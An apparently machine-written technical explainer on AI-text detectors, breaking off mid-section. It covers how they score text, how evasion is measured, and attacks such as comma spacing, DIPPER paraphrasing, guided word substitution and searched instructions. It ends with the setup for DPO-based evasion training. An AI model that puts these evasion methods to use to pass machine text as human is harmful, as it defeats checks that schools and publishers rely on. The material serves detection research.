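# Training language models to evade AI-text and AI-code detectors with PPO, DPO and GRPO

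## How detectors score text and code, and how evasion is measured

A detector of machine-generated content is a program that scores a piece of text or code, usually giving a higher score the more likely it is that a language model wrote it. Schools run detectors on student essays, and publishers and online platforms run them on submissions and posts. Anyone who can get scores for text they choose can also use those scores to train a language model, called the policy, to produce output that scores low and so passes as human. This is called evasion training.

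Language models can be trained to evade detectors through reinforcement learning or preference training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates outputs, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-reward outputs more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) both work this way. Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common form. When a detector's scores determine the rewards or preferences, training favors outputs that the detector scores as more human.

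What the policy learns therefore depends on what the detector measures, and many detectors measure the probabilities that a language model assigns to words.

### Token probability and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection with proprietary models, gives an example where the token after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with probability 0.24 and "Donald" with probability 0.11. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token from this distribution and appends it. To score existing text, it runs the same computation and looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next.

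The probability of a whole passage is the product of these token probabilities. That product is tiny, so detectors work with its logarithm, which is a sum. For a passage $x$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\log p(x).$$

The second quantity is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token. Perplexity is its exponential. In the example, "Joe" adds 0.99 to the total surprise and "Donald" adds 2.21. A perplexity of 9 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among nine equally likely options.

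Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, say this is because a model learns the collective habits of many writers in training and so favours statistically likely words, while a single human writer picks words to suit a meaning and a context. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured average perplexity under the model LLaMA 7B in *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million generated texts, and found 9.09 for human documents, 5.01 for GPT-4 and 3.39 for ChatGPT. But the base version of MPT, without chat training, averaged 14.0, so machine text can have higher perplexity than human text even when no one is trying to evade detection.

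### Supervised detectors

A supervised detector is a classifier that its builders train on labelled human and machine examples. It usually starts from a pre-trained network that turns a passage into a vector $h(x)$, and a final layer converts the vector into a probability:

$$p(\text{machine} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until machine examples score near 1 and human examples near 0.

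OpenAI's 2019 detector is the standard example. OpenAI trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained network, to distinguish GPT-2 output from web text. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, the detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that publishing the detector could help adversaries evade it.

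Such a classifier is more reliable on text from the models it was trained on than on text from other models. When Bao and colleagues ran the larger RoBERTa detector on news, stories and biomedical answers, its average AUROC (a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.69 for ChatGPT's text and 0.56 for GPT-4's. *MAGE* (2023) tried to fix this with more varied data, from ten human datasets and 27 generating models, and a classifier built on Longformer, a network for long documents. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar kinds of text and 0.95 on text from model families held out of training.

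In the MAGE experiments, the human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged had unusually low perplexity, and the machine texts that it missed had unusually high perplexity. The classifier was not given perplexity as an input, so a supervised detector can learn to rely partly on the same cue that zero-shot detectors compute directly.

### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. The simplest one labels a passage machine-made when its average log probability under a language model exceeds a threshold. In its 2019 report, OpenAI tested a version of this using GPT-2's own probabilities and got 83–85% accuracy on text sampled from the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step.

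The plain rule is weak because the detector doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If a user asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the output is predictable given the request. Without the request, "capybara" next to "astrophysicist" is improbable, so the detector computes a high perplexity and labels the text human.

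Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got round the raw level of probability by comparing a passage with its near neighbours. A second model masks short spans of the passage and fills them in again, which produces about a hundred slight rewrites $\tilde{x}$. The detector then computes

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big],$$

divides by the spread of the rewrites' scores, and labels the passage machine-made if the result exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is geometrical. Text that a model generated tends to sit near a local peak of that model's log probability, so almost any small change moves it downhill; human text sits on no such peak, and changes go either way. Under some approximations $d(x)$ is proportional to the negative trace of the matrix of second derivatives, hence the name "probability curvature". On news articles from five models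 the average AUROC was 0.97, against 0.83 for plain log probability. The price is a hundred or so model runs for every passage.

Fast-DetectGPT removes that price. It leaves the passage as it stands and, at each position, compares the token that is there with the alternatives that could have been:

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}.$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when a model redraws every token, each given the original text before it. Suppose that three tokens are possible at one position, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected log probability of a random draw is −0.80. If the passage has the first token there, its log probability of −0.36 is about 0.4 above the expected value; if it has the third, its log probability of −2.30 is 1.5 below. These differences add up to a large positive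 total in a text that has the likely token at most positions. Bao and colleagues found that machine passages typically score around 3 and human ones close to 0. The method needs only one run of the model, which made it about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, and average AUROC on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text rose from 0.72 to 0.93. *FIBER* (2026), a detector that combines several signals, still uses this score as its primary one.

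Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, deals with the capybara problem by division. It uses two closely related models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and asks how surprising the text is compared with how surprising any machine continuation would be at the same places:

$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(x)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x)}, \qquad \log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} M_1(x)_i \cdot \log M_2(x)_i.$$

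$M_1(x)_i$ is the full list of probabilities that the first model gives at position $i$, so the denominator is the average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions. An unusual topic raises both the numerator and the denominator. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 machine-made. Binoculars gives machine text low scores, while the other detectors give it high ones, so anyone who compares them must first flip the sign, as *DACTYL* (2025) points out.

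*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) found that detection methods with AUROCs above 0.9 on older benchmarks did much worse on text from 17 newer models. To address this, it keeps the Fast-DetectGPT formula but trains the scoring model so that human passages score near zero and machine passages score near a chosen positive value.

### Detectors of writing style

A different approach ignores how probable the words are and looks at how the author writes. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, used a network $f$ that turns a handful of documents into a vector. Its training material was Reddit comments by five million people. The training pulls together the vectors of texts by one author, written at different times, and pushes apart those of different authors, so that topic matters less and habit more. Machine text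 plays no part in this basic version. It enters at detection time, when the user supplies a few known samples $x_1,\dots,x_K$ from the suspect model, and the score of new documents is the cosine similarity

$$s(x') = \cos\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_K),\, f(x')\big).$$

Above a threshold, the detector attributes the new documents to the same source.

In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) learn style without author labels. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes, and train an encoder to help a model restore a human text from its machine paraphrase. With five samples from the suspect model, their detector scored 96 on AUROC restricted to thresholds that flag at most 1% of human texts, where 50 is guessing. Binoculars scored 69 and Fast-DetectGPT 65. The comparison slightly favours the style detector,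 since the other two get no samples. With only one sample, it matched Binoculars. A second version needs no samples from the suspect model. It learns a region around machine text in general and labels a passage human if its vector lies far from the centre of that region, on the assumption that people's styles vary more than models' do.

All three families analyze finished text and don't need the model owner's help, unlike watermarking, in which the generator embeds a statistical pattern in the text as it produces it. They can also be applied to source code, which is also a sequence of tokens, though code has some additional cues in its layout, naming and comments.

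### From scores to error rates

A detector labels a text as machine-made when its score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts above the threshold, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts above it. Careful evaluators fix the FPR and report the TPR. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sorts the scores of $m$ human texts from low to high, sets $k = \lfloor \alpha m \rfloor$ for a target FPR of $\alpha$, and uses the $(m-k)$-th score as the threshold. With 1,000 human texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and at most ten of those texts lie above it. The FPR on new text can differ from the target, so both are worth reporting.

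Applying a naive cut-off of 0.5 to every detector produces very different false-positive rates. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces RAID figures showing that, at this cut-off, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of human texts, a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT output flagged 15.8%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. Scores of 0.5 from different detectors are therefore hardly comparable.

How low the false positive rate should be depends on who is harmed by mistakes. At 1%, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays wrongly flags about 100 of them. Dugan and colleagues used 5%, *NormDetect* (2026) compares seventeen detectors at 0.1%, and Hans and colleagues used rates as low as 0.01%. Evasion studies often use 1%.

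AUROC avoids the choice of threshold altogether. It is the probability that a random machine text scores above a random human text:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{machine}}) > s(x_{\text{human}})\big).$$

It therefore measures ranking, which an attack can preserve even while making the detector misclassify many samples. In an invented example with ten scores, the detector's threshold is 0.50 and an attacker lowers the score of every machine-written sample by 0.30.

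| Texts | Scores | Flagged at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 | 0 of 5 |
| Machine, before | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 | 5 of 5 |
| Machine, after | 0.32, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 | 0 of 5 |

The attack lowers accuracy from ten out of ten to five out of ten, and the detector no longer catches any of the machine texts. AUROC is the fraction of machine-human pairs in which the machine text scores higher. It falls from 1.00 to 0.96, because the machine text scored higher in all 25 pairs before the attack and in 24 after it. In the exception, the machine text scored 0.32 and the human text 0.35.

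In this toy case, a new threshold just above 0.35 would recover four of the five. But recalibrating on human text does not always work. Suppose 1% of human texts score very high, which keeps the threshold for a 1% FPR high. If an attacker moves the score of every machine text just below those texts but above the other 99% of human texts, TPR at 1% FPR falls to zero even though AUROC is 0.99.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model with GRPO and tested it on the MAGE detector, which they had not used in training. AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.891, which would suggest that the detector still worked fairly well, but TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.843 to 0.089.

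Even without an attacker, a detector with a high AUROC can misclassify many human texts as AI-written. On text from unfamiliar domains, the MAGE classifier kept an AUROC of 0.93 but wrongly flagged 61.95% of the human texts because their scores had risen above the decision threshold. In this case, adjusting the threshold using 0.1% of the in-domain data raised average recall over the two classes from 68% to 82%.

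Papers on evasion often report the attack success rate (1 − TPR), the share of machine texts that the detector labels human at the stated threshold. This figure needs a baseline, the rate for unaltered machine text. At 1% FPR in the StealthRL tests, four detectors missed an average of 55% of unaltered machine texts, and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector missed 80%. A 90% attack success rate against an old detector may therefore be due more to the detector's weakness than to the attack.

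### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker who has a detector's code and weights can compute gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. Anyone who downloads an open detector can do this.

Evasion training can work with less access to the detector. For PPO and GRPO, a numerical score for each submitted text is enough, because it can serve as the reward. Ranganath and Ramesh deliberately used only these scores, although their detectors were open. DPO requires only a record of which of two outputs scored as more human. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, built their preference pairs this way when they reproduced an earlier DPO attack.

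A yes-or-no label carries much less information than a score. At a threshold of 0.50, outputs that score 0.95 and 0.55 get the same label, so a policy trained on labels gets no reward for lowering its score from 0.95 to 0.55. Labels are still usable, as in the prompting attack OUTFOX, which shows a language model examples with the detector's labels and asks for text that would pass.

An attacker with no access to the target detector can train against a substitute, either public or home-made, and hope for transfer, meaning evasion of a detector that the training never used. For their own attack, Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their paraphraser's output from human writing and used it to pick the preferred outputs for DPO. The attacker with the least access is the one Dugan and colleagues assumed for RAID, who has no knowledge of the detector, gets a single try, and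 is limited to ready-made edits such as misspellings or an off-the-shelf paraphrase.

The StealthRL policy needed detector scores only during training. Afterwards, it rewrote each text once without querying a detector, so an operator watching for repeated drafts of the same document would see none.

The term "white-box" means different things in different papers. In attack papers it usually means that the attacker can inspect the detector's internals. In the DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT papers it means that the detector can use the probabilities of the model that may have written the text, while "black-box" means that it must use another model's.

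"Adversarial training" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean training a generator against a detector, which is evasion training. In the older and stricter sense, it means training the detector on output made to fool it, as a defence. The two have opposite aims, but a system can alternate between them. RADAR, for example, uses PPO to train a paraphraser to evade a detector, and trains the detector on the paraphrases.

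## Evasion without training, and the theoretical limit on detection

Most early attacks on detectors of ChatGPT-era text edited the output or changed the prompt, without modifying the generating model. The main experiments date from 2023 and used models and detectors that are now old, so their numbers are outdated, but they are the baseline for judging what training adds.

The simplest attack, from *Evade ChatGPT Detectors via a Single Space* (Cai and Cui, 2023), puts a space before one randomly chosen comma in each paragraph of ChatGPT's answers. The share of answers that passed as human rose from about 20% to nearly 100% on two public detectors, GPTZero and HelloSimpleAI, but the attack failed on a third, MPU. One answer that got past both detectors began "As an AI language model". HelloSimpleAI is a RoBERTa classifier, and RoBERTa encodes a comma after a space as a different, much rarer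 token than a comma after a letter. Anyone who runs a detector can undo this attack by deleting stray spaces, but rewording is harder to undo.

### Paraphrasing, and a store of past outputs

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning roughly the same but changes its words, and so changes the token probabilities that zero-shot detectors measure. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser, to test how much this affects detection. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs and takes the surrounding text into account, whereas most earlier paraphrasers worked on one sentence at a time.

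Its training data came from novels. A foreign novel often has several English translations, and two translations of the same paragraph are paraphrases of each other. Krishna and colleagues matched up the sentences in such pairs, shuffled the sentences of one version, and trained the model to turn it into the other. They labeled each of the 6.3 million training pairs with two numbers, one for how much the vocabulary differed and one for how much the order had changed. Users set these numbers themselves, so they can alter a text only as much as they need to. The training did not use a detector.

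The attack was tested on 300-token texts from GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5, each paraphrased once, with every detector's threshold set at a 1% false positive rate. On GPT-2 XL's continuations of Wikipedia passages, the strongest setting cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, but a watermark detector still caught 57%. The other drops are less impressive because the detectors were already missing most of the text before it was paraphrased. The detection rate of OpenAI's 2023 classifier fell from 30.0% to 15.6% on GPT-3.5's continuations, and only from 40.5% to 38.1% on the model's long answers to questions. OpenAI withdrew that classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

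A similarity model measured how well the paraphrases preserved meaning. It gives pairs of human translations an average score of 0.76, and between 88% and almost all of the paraphrases scored higher, depending on the model and the setting.

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that ignores style and probability altogether. The company that runs a language model stores every output $y_1,\dots,y_N$. When someone submits a candidate text $y'$, the company converts it to a vector and looks for the closest match:

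$$\text{score}(y') = \max_{i}\ \cos\big(f(y'),\, f(y_i)\big).$$

The company reports a text as its own if the text's similarity score against a stored answer is above a threshold. A paraphrase should still resemble its source because it keeps most of the content. BM25, a standard keyword-search method, worked better than neural vectors. With 3,000 stored answers, it detected 96–98% of the most heavily paraphrased answers, while the best competing detector caught 38–56%.

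A real store would be far larger and would contain more accidental matches to human text. As the store grew from one million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style text. The method caught under 25% of texts that were 20 tokens long, but its performance levelled off at about 50 tokens. Storage is cheap, and Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need five terabytes a month. The more serious limits are that the company must keep its users' outputs, which is a privacy risk, and that nobody can keep such a store for a model that people run on their own computers.

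### Paraphrasing in rounds

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, attacked the store by running machine texts through DIPPER up to five times in a row. The search still found almost all of the texts after one round, but its accuracy was below 60% after five.

Krishna and colleagues considered repeated paraphrasing but left it out because they expected it to change the meaning too much. Sadasivan and colleagues measured this change on 20 passages, with three raters for each paraphrase. After one round of DIPPER, 70% of the ratings for preserved content were 4 or 5 out of 5, and after five rounds 61% were. A question-answering model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95.5% when it read the paraphrases instead of the originals.

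A rating of 4 allowed for minor factual changes, but some examples printed in the paper contain larger ones. In one, Llama-2-7B rewrote a report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team. By the third round, it had changed the team to Northern Ireland's and the wins over Bulgaria and Greece to wins over Spain and Scotland. An attacker who needs the facts to be right would have to check every text.

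Results against ordinary detectors were mixed. A small sentence-by-sentence paraphraser lowered DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-2 text from 0.965 to 0.598, but OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector still caught 92% at 1% FPR, down from 100%. Its detection rate fell to 80% when the attacker made ten paraphrases of each passage and used the detector's scores to pick the best.

A later version of the paper adds tests on Llama-2-13B, with a smaller Llama as the paraphraser. The first round of paraphrasing lowered the TPR of a plain log-probability detector from 0.99 to 0.65, and four more rounds lowered it only to 0.48. The MAGE detector's TPR fell from 0.46 to 0.42 over all five rounds. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors held up because their training data included human articles from the same news collection as the test, which would make them look more robust than they are.

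### Word substitution and searched instructions

Both paraphrasing attacks assume that the attacker has a paraphraser whose output no detector recognises. *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and tests attacks in which the same detector covers both the model that wrote the text and the model that helps the attacker.

In their first method the helper only suggests synonyms that fit the context. The attacker then looks for the combination of substitutions that minimises the detector's score $f$:

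$$\min_{Y'} f(Y') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(y'_k \neq y_k) \le \epsilon m,$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the original words and $\epsilon$ is the share that the attacker may change, here 20%. Without access to the detector, the attacker substitutes at random or, against a watermark, replaces words at the points where a language model is least sure what comes next. With access, an evolutionary search keeps the versions that score lowest, combines them and tries again, at a cost of about 70 queries per text.

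Their second method changes the prompt. The attacker adds an instruction to imitate the style of a sample passage, and searches for a combination of instruction and passage that evades the detector. The model proposes new wordings of the instruction, and its lowest-scoring outputs serve as candidate passages. After the search, the attacker adds the same text to every new prompt and doesn't query the detector again.

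Shi and colleagues tried both methods on ChatGPT's long answers to questions, against OpenAI's 2023 classifier at its own threshold:

| Attack | Detector queries for each new text | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.871 | 54% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | none | 0.762 | 27% |
| Random substitution | none | 0.590 | 2% |
| Searched instruction | none | 0.667 | 21% |
| Guided substitution | about 70 | 0.315 | 0% |

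Using the detector's scores to guide substitution helped most where the detector was strong. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector was good at identifying GPT-2's output. Of the GPT-2 texts that it had caught, only 2% evaded it after random substitution and 4% after DIPPER, compared with 68% after guided substitution.

The substitutions also made the text worse. On news text, guided substitution against DetectGPT lowered raters' fluency scores from 2.79 to 2.35 out of 3, and their plausibility scores from 2.76 to 2.40. In an example from the watermark tests, substitution changed a sentence about where breast cancer spreads into one about bone cancer.

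Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, later ran Shi and colleagues' instruction search against a different classifier of ChatGPT text, with uneven results. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.40 on news but only from 0.93 to 0.90 on long answers. The researchers think such instructions work because developers usually collect a detector's machine-written examples with only a few prompts, so the classifier learns traits of the answers to those prompts and fails when an instruction changes them.

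Park and colleagues tested this with their own search method. They asked a model how its answers differed from human ones and turned the differences into instructions. With one version of ChatGPT, the instructions hurt the classifier they targeted much more than they hurt DetectGPT on long answers, as the explanation predicts. With a later version, they also lowered a simple perplexity detector's performance from 0.97 to 0.56, so the weakness can't lie only in one classifier's training data.

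*An Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors Across Multiple Domains and Models* tested a set of detectors that included the newer Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, and found that moderate effort with prompts was still enough to evade detection to a significant degree.

### The total variation bound

These attacks beat particular detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that how well any detector could do depends on how much human and machine text overlap.

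Let $H$ be the distribution of human text and $M$ the distribution of machine text, so that each gives a probability to every possible passage. Take any set $A$ of passages and compare the probability that a machine text falls in $A$ with the probability that a human text does. The total variation distance is the largest such gap:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_{A}\ \big|M(A) - H(A)\big|.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no passage in common.

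A detector with a threshold picks out one such set, the passages that it flags. For that set, $M(A)$ is the true positive rate and $H(A)$ is the false positive rate, so the gap between the two rates cannot exceed TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \min(\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV},\ 1).$$

AUROC, which the previous section defined as a probability of correct ranking, is also the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. Writing $x$ for the FPR and integrating the limit gives

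$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}} (x + \mathrm{TV})\,dx + \int_{1-\mathrm{TV}}^{1} 1\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |

The last column shows that, at a TV of 0.5, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 must miss at least 49% of machine texts if it flags 1% of human texts.

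The best possible detector may not reach this upper bound. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any human distribution there is some machine distribution for which a detector does reach it, but they constructed that machine distribution for the purpose. For every pair of distributions, the best detector has an AUROC of at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, because a detector that flags exactly the passages that are likelier under $M$ than under $H$ has a gap between TPR and FPR equal to TV. So at a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68.

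An attack can defeat a detector even when TV is large. Shi and colleagues' guided substitutions lowered DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-2 XL's news text to 0.039, meaning that DetectGPT rated the attacked text as more human than real human text in about 96% of pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would therefore give a detector with an AUROC of 0.961, which, by the bound, requires a TV of at least 0.72. This estimate is rough because the test used 100 examples, but the attacked text was clearly far from the theoretical limit.

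Whether the limit matters in practice depends on whether TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it does and offer two experiments as evidence. In the first, small networks learned an artificial three-token language, and the larger ones came closer to its true distribution. In the second, they compared GPT-2 models of four sizes with the web text that GPT-2 imitates, and the estimated TV was lower for larger models. But to make this estimate possible, they had to sort the vocabulary into five classes, which discards most of the information a detector could use.

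Both experiments also involve models trained only to match a body of text, whereas chat models get further training towards other goals. In the RAID figures, text from GPT-4 and ChatGPT had much lower perplexity than human writing, so a more capable model is not necessarily a closer match to human text. This caveat doesn't apply to an attacker who trains a model specifically to match human text, and Sadasivan and colleagues foresaw that attackers might train models to mimic a particular group of people.

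Krishna and colleagues object that the proof does not apply to their store of past outputs, because a search doesn't depend on how good the text is. More exactly, the store changes which distributions are relevant, because the detector now checks whether a passage is close to a stored output rather than whether it looks like something the model might write. Few human passages are close to a stored output, so TV is near 1, and so is the ceiling on detection.

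Sadasivan and colleagues also apply the bound to paraphrasing attacks, by considering all the ways of expressing a given passage. If the paraphraser's versions resemble those that people would write, any detector must either miss many of the paraphrases or flag many of the human-written versions.

### Which humans?

The bound depends on which distribution of human text $H$ represents. A model's output might match the average of everything people write and still be easy for a teacher to distinguish from the writing of a student whose work they have read all year. For that teacher, $H$ is the student's writing, and TV may be close to 1.

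The opposite case, in which a model's text is close to the writing of a particular group, is worse for the people in that group. Suppose the TV between the model's text and the group's writing is only 0.2, where the group might be people who write in a second language. A detector that catches 80% of the machine text must then flag at least 60% of the group's texts. If the group is small, the overall false positive rate can still be 1%, so it would not reveal the problem.

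### One document or many

The bound concerns a decision about a single sample. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023) responds that a detector often has more than one. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If all $n$ posts come from the same source, the relevant distance is between whole collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, as long as the two distributions differ at all.

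For the proof, let $\delta$ be the TV for one text. Then there is a set $A$ that contains a share $p$ of human texts and a share $p+\delta$ of machine texts. The detector counts how many of the $n$ texts fall in $A$ and puts its threshold halfway between the two expected counts. For example, suppose $A$ contains 50% of human texts and 70% of machine texts, so that $\delta = 0.2$. Out of 100 texts, about 50 should fall in $A$ if the source is human and about 70 if it is a machine. With a threshold of 60, the detector flags about 3% of human sources and about 99% of machine ones. With only one text, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.68.

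To reach an AUROC of $\varepsilon$, Chakraborty and colleagues derive

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$ and an AUROC of 0.95, that comes to 93 texts. Halving $\delta$ to 0.1 raises the number to 369, because it grows with $1/\delta^2$. The derivation assumes that the best detector reaches Sadasivan's upper bound, which is too generous. Using the lower bound of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$ instead changes the requirement to $\frac{2}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$, or 150 texts for $\delta = 0.2$. The conclusion still holds, but detection takes somewhat more texts. Both formulas also assume that the detector knows which set $A$ to count, whereas a real detector has to learn it.

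In their experiments, a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 with one sample and 0.97 with two samples from the same source. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, adding two independent scores would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the classifier trained on pairs probably gained in some other way as well. Existing detectors also improved with longer passages, from an AUROC of around 0.5 to around 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

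Sadasivan and colleagues answer that the samples are rarely independent. Sentences in one document share a topic and an author, so the tenth adds less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues do cover dependent samples, with extra terms that grow with $\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_j (c_j - 1)\rho_j$, where $c_j$ is the number of samples in group $j$ and $\rho_j$ measures how strongly they depend on each other. The other objections are that a teacher can't ask a student for another hundred essays, and that an account may mix machine posts with human ones.

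The two results are therefore compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection (2023)*, a survey, calls the single-sample conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of texts. That criticism is fair for bots and content farms, but for one short essay the single-sample bound is the relevant one. In experiments on trained evasion, Rivera Soto and colleagues likewise found that text from their own paraphraser evaded every detector they tried but became distinguishable again as the number of documents grew.

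No early attack used a detector's scores to change a model's weights. DIPPER is a paraphraser trained on translated novels, and it rewrites a text the same way regardless of the detector. Guided substitution uses the detector, but it needs about 70 more queries for each new text. An instruction found by search can be reused on new prompts, but the model is unchanged and may not follow it well. Evasion training uses the detector's scores to update the policy's weights, so the policy can apply what it learned to new outputs without another search.

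## Training a generator on detector preferences with DPO

If the detector's score were all that counted in evasion training, the best policy would be to print the one text that the detector rates most human, whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ with "human" score $r(x,y)$, the training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

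$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more heavily. The penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already writes well, but it doesn't measure the quality of the writing.

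### The best policy for a given penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Rearranging the two terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$, the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $\pi$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the detector's "human" score.

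Suppose only two outputs are possible. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and their "human" scores are 0.1 and 0.9.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the second output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the unnormalised weights are $0.8\,e^{0.2} = 0.98$ and $0.2\,e^{1.8} = 1.21$, so the second output has probability $1.21/2.19 = 0.55$.

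The objective has no term that stops the policy at human-level scores. If human texts averaged 0.54 on this detector, $\beta = 0.5$ would match that average, and a smaller $\beta$ would overshoot it. *Humanizing the Machine* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) proves more generally that, for a model that starts out scoring low, some value of $\beta$ brings its average score exactly to the human average. But two sets of texts with equal averages can still be distinguishable. The policy in the example produces only scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so if human texts all scored close to 0.54, the spread of scores would still distinguish the two sets.

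The solution can only reweight what the reference model already produces. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) concludes that if the reference model almost never writes text that the detector classifies as human, preference training can't make it do so, however large the reward. Strictly, this holds only for outputs with a probability of exactly zero. If the second output in the example had a reference probability of one in a million, $\beta = 0.05$ would still raise it to about 0.9. In practice, though, an attacker who samples training examples from such a model will rarely see the output that training should favour.

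### From the objective to a loss on pairs

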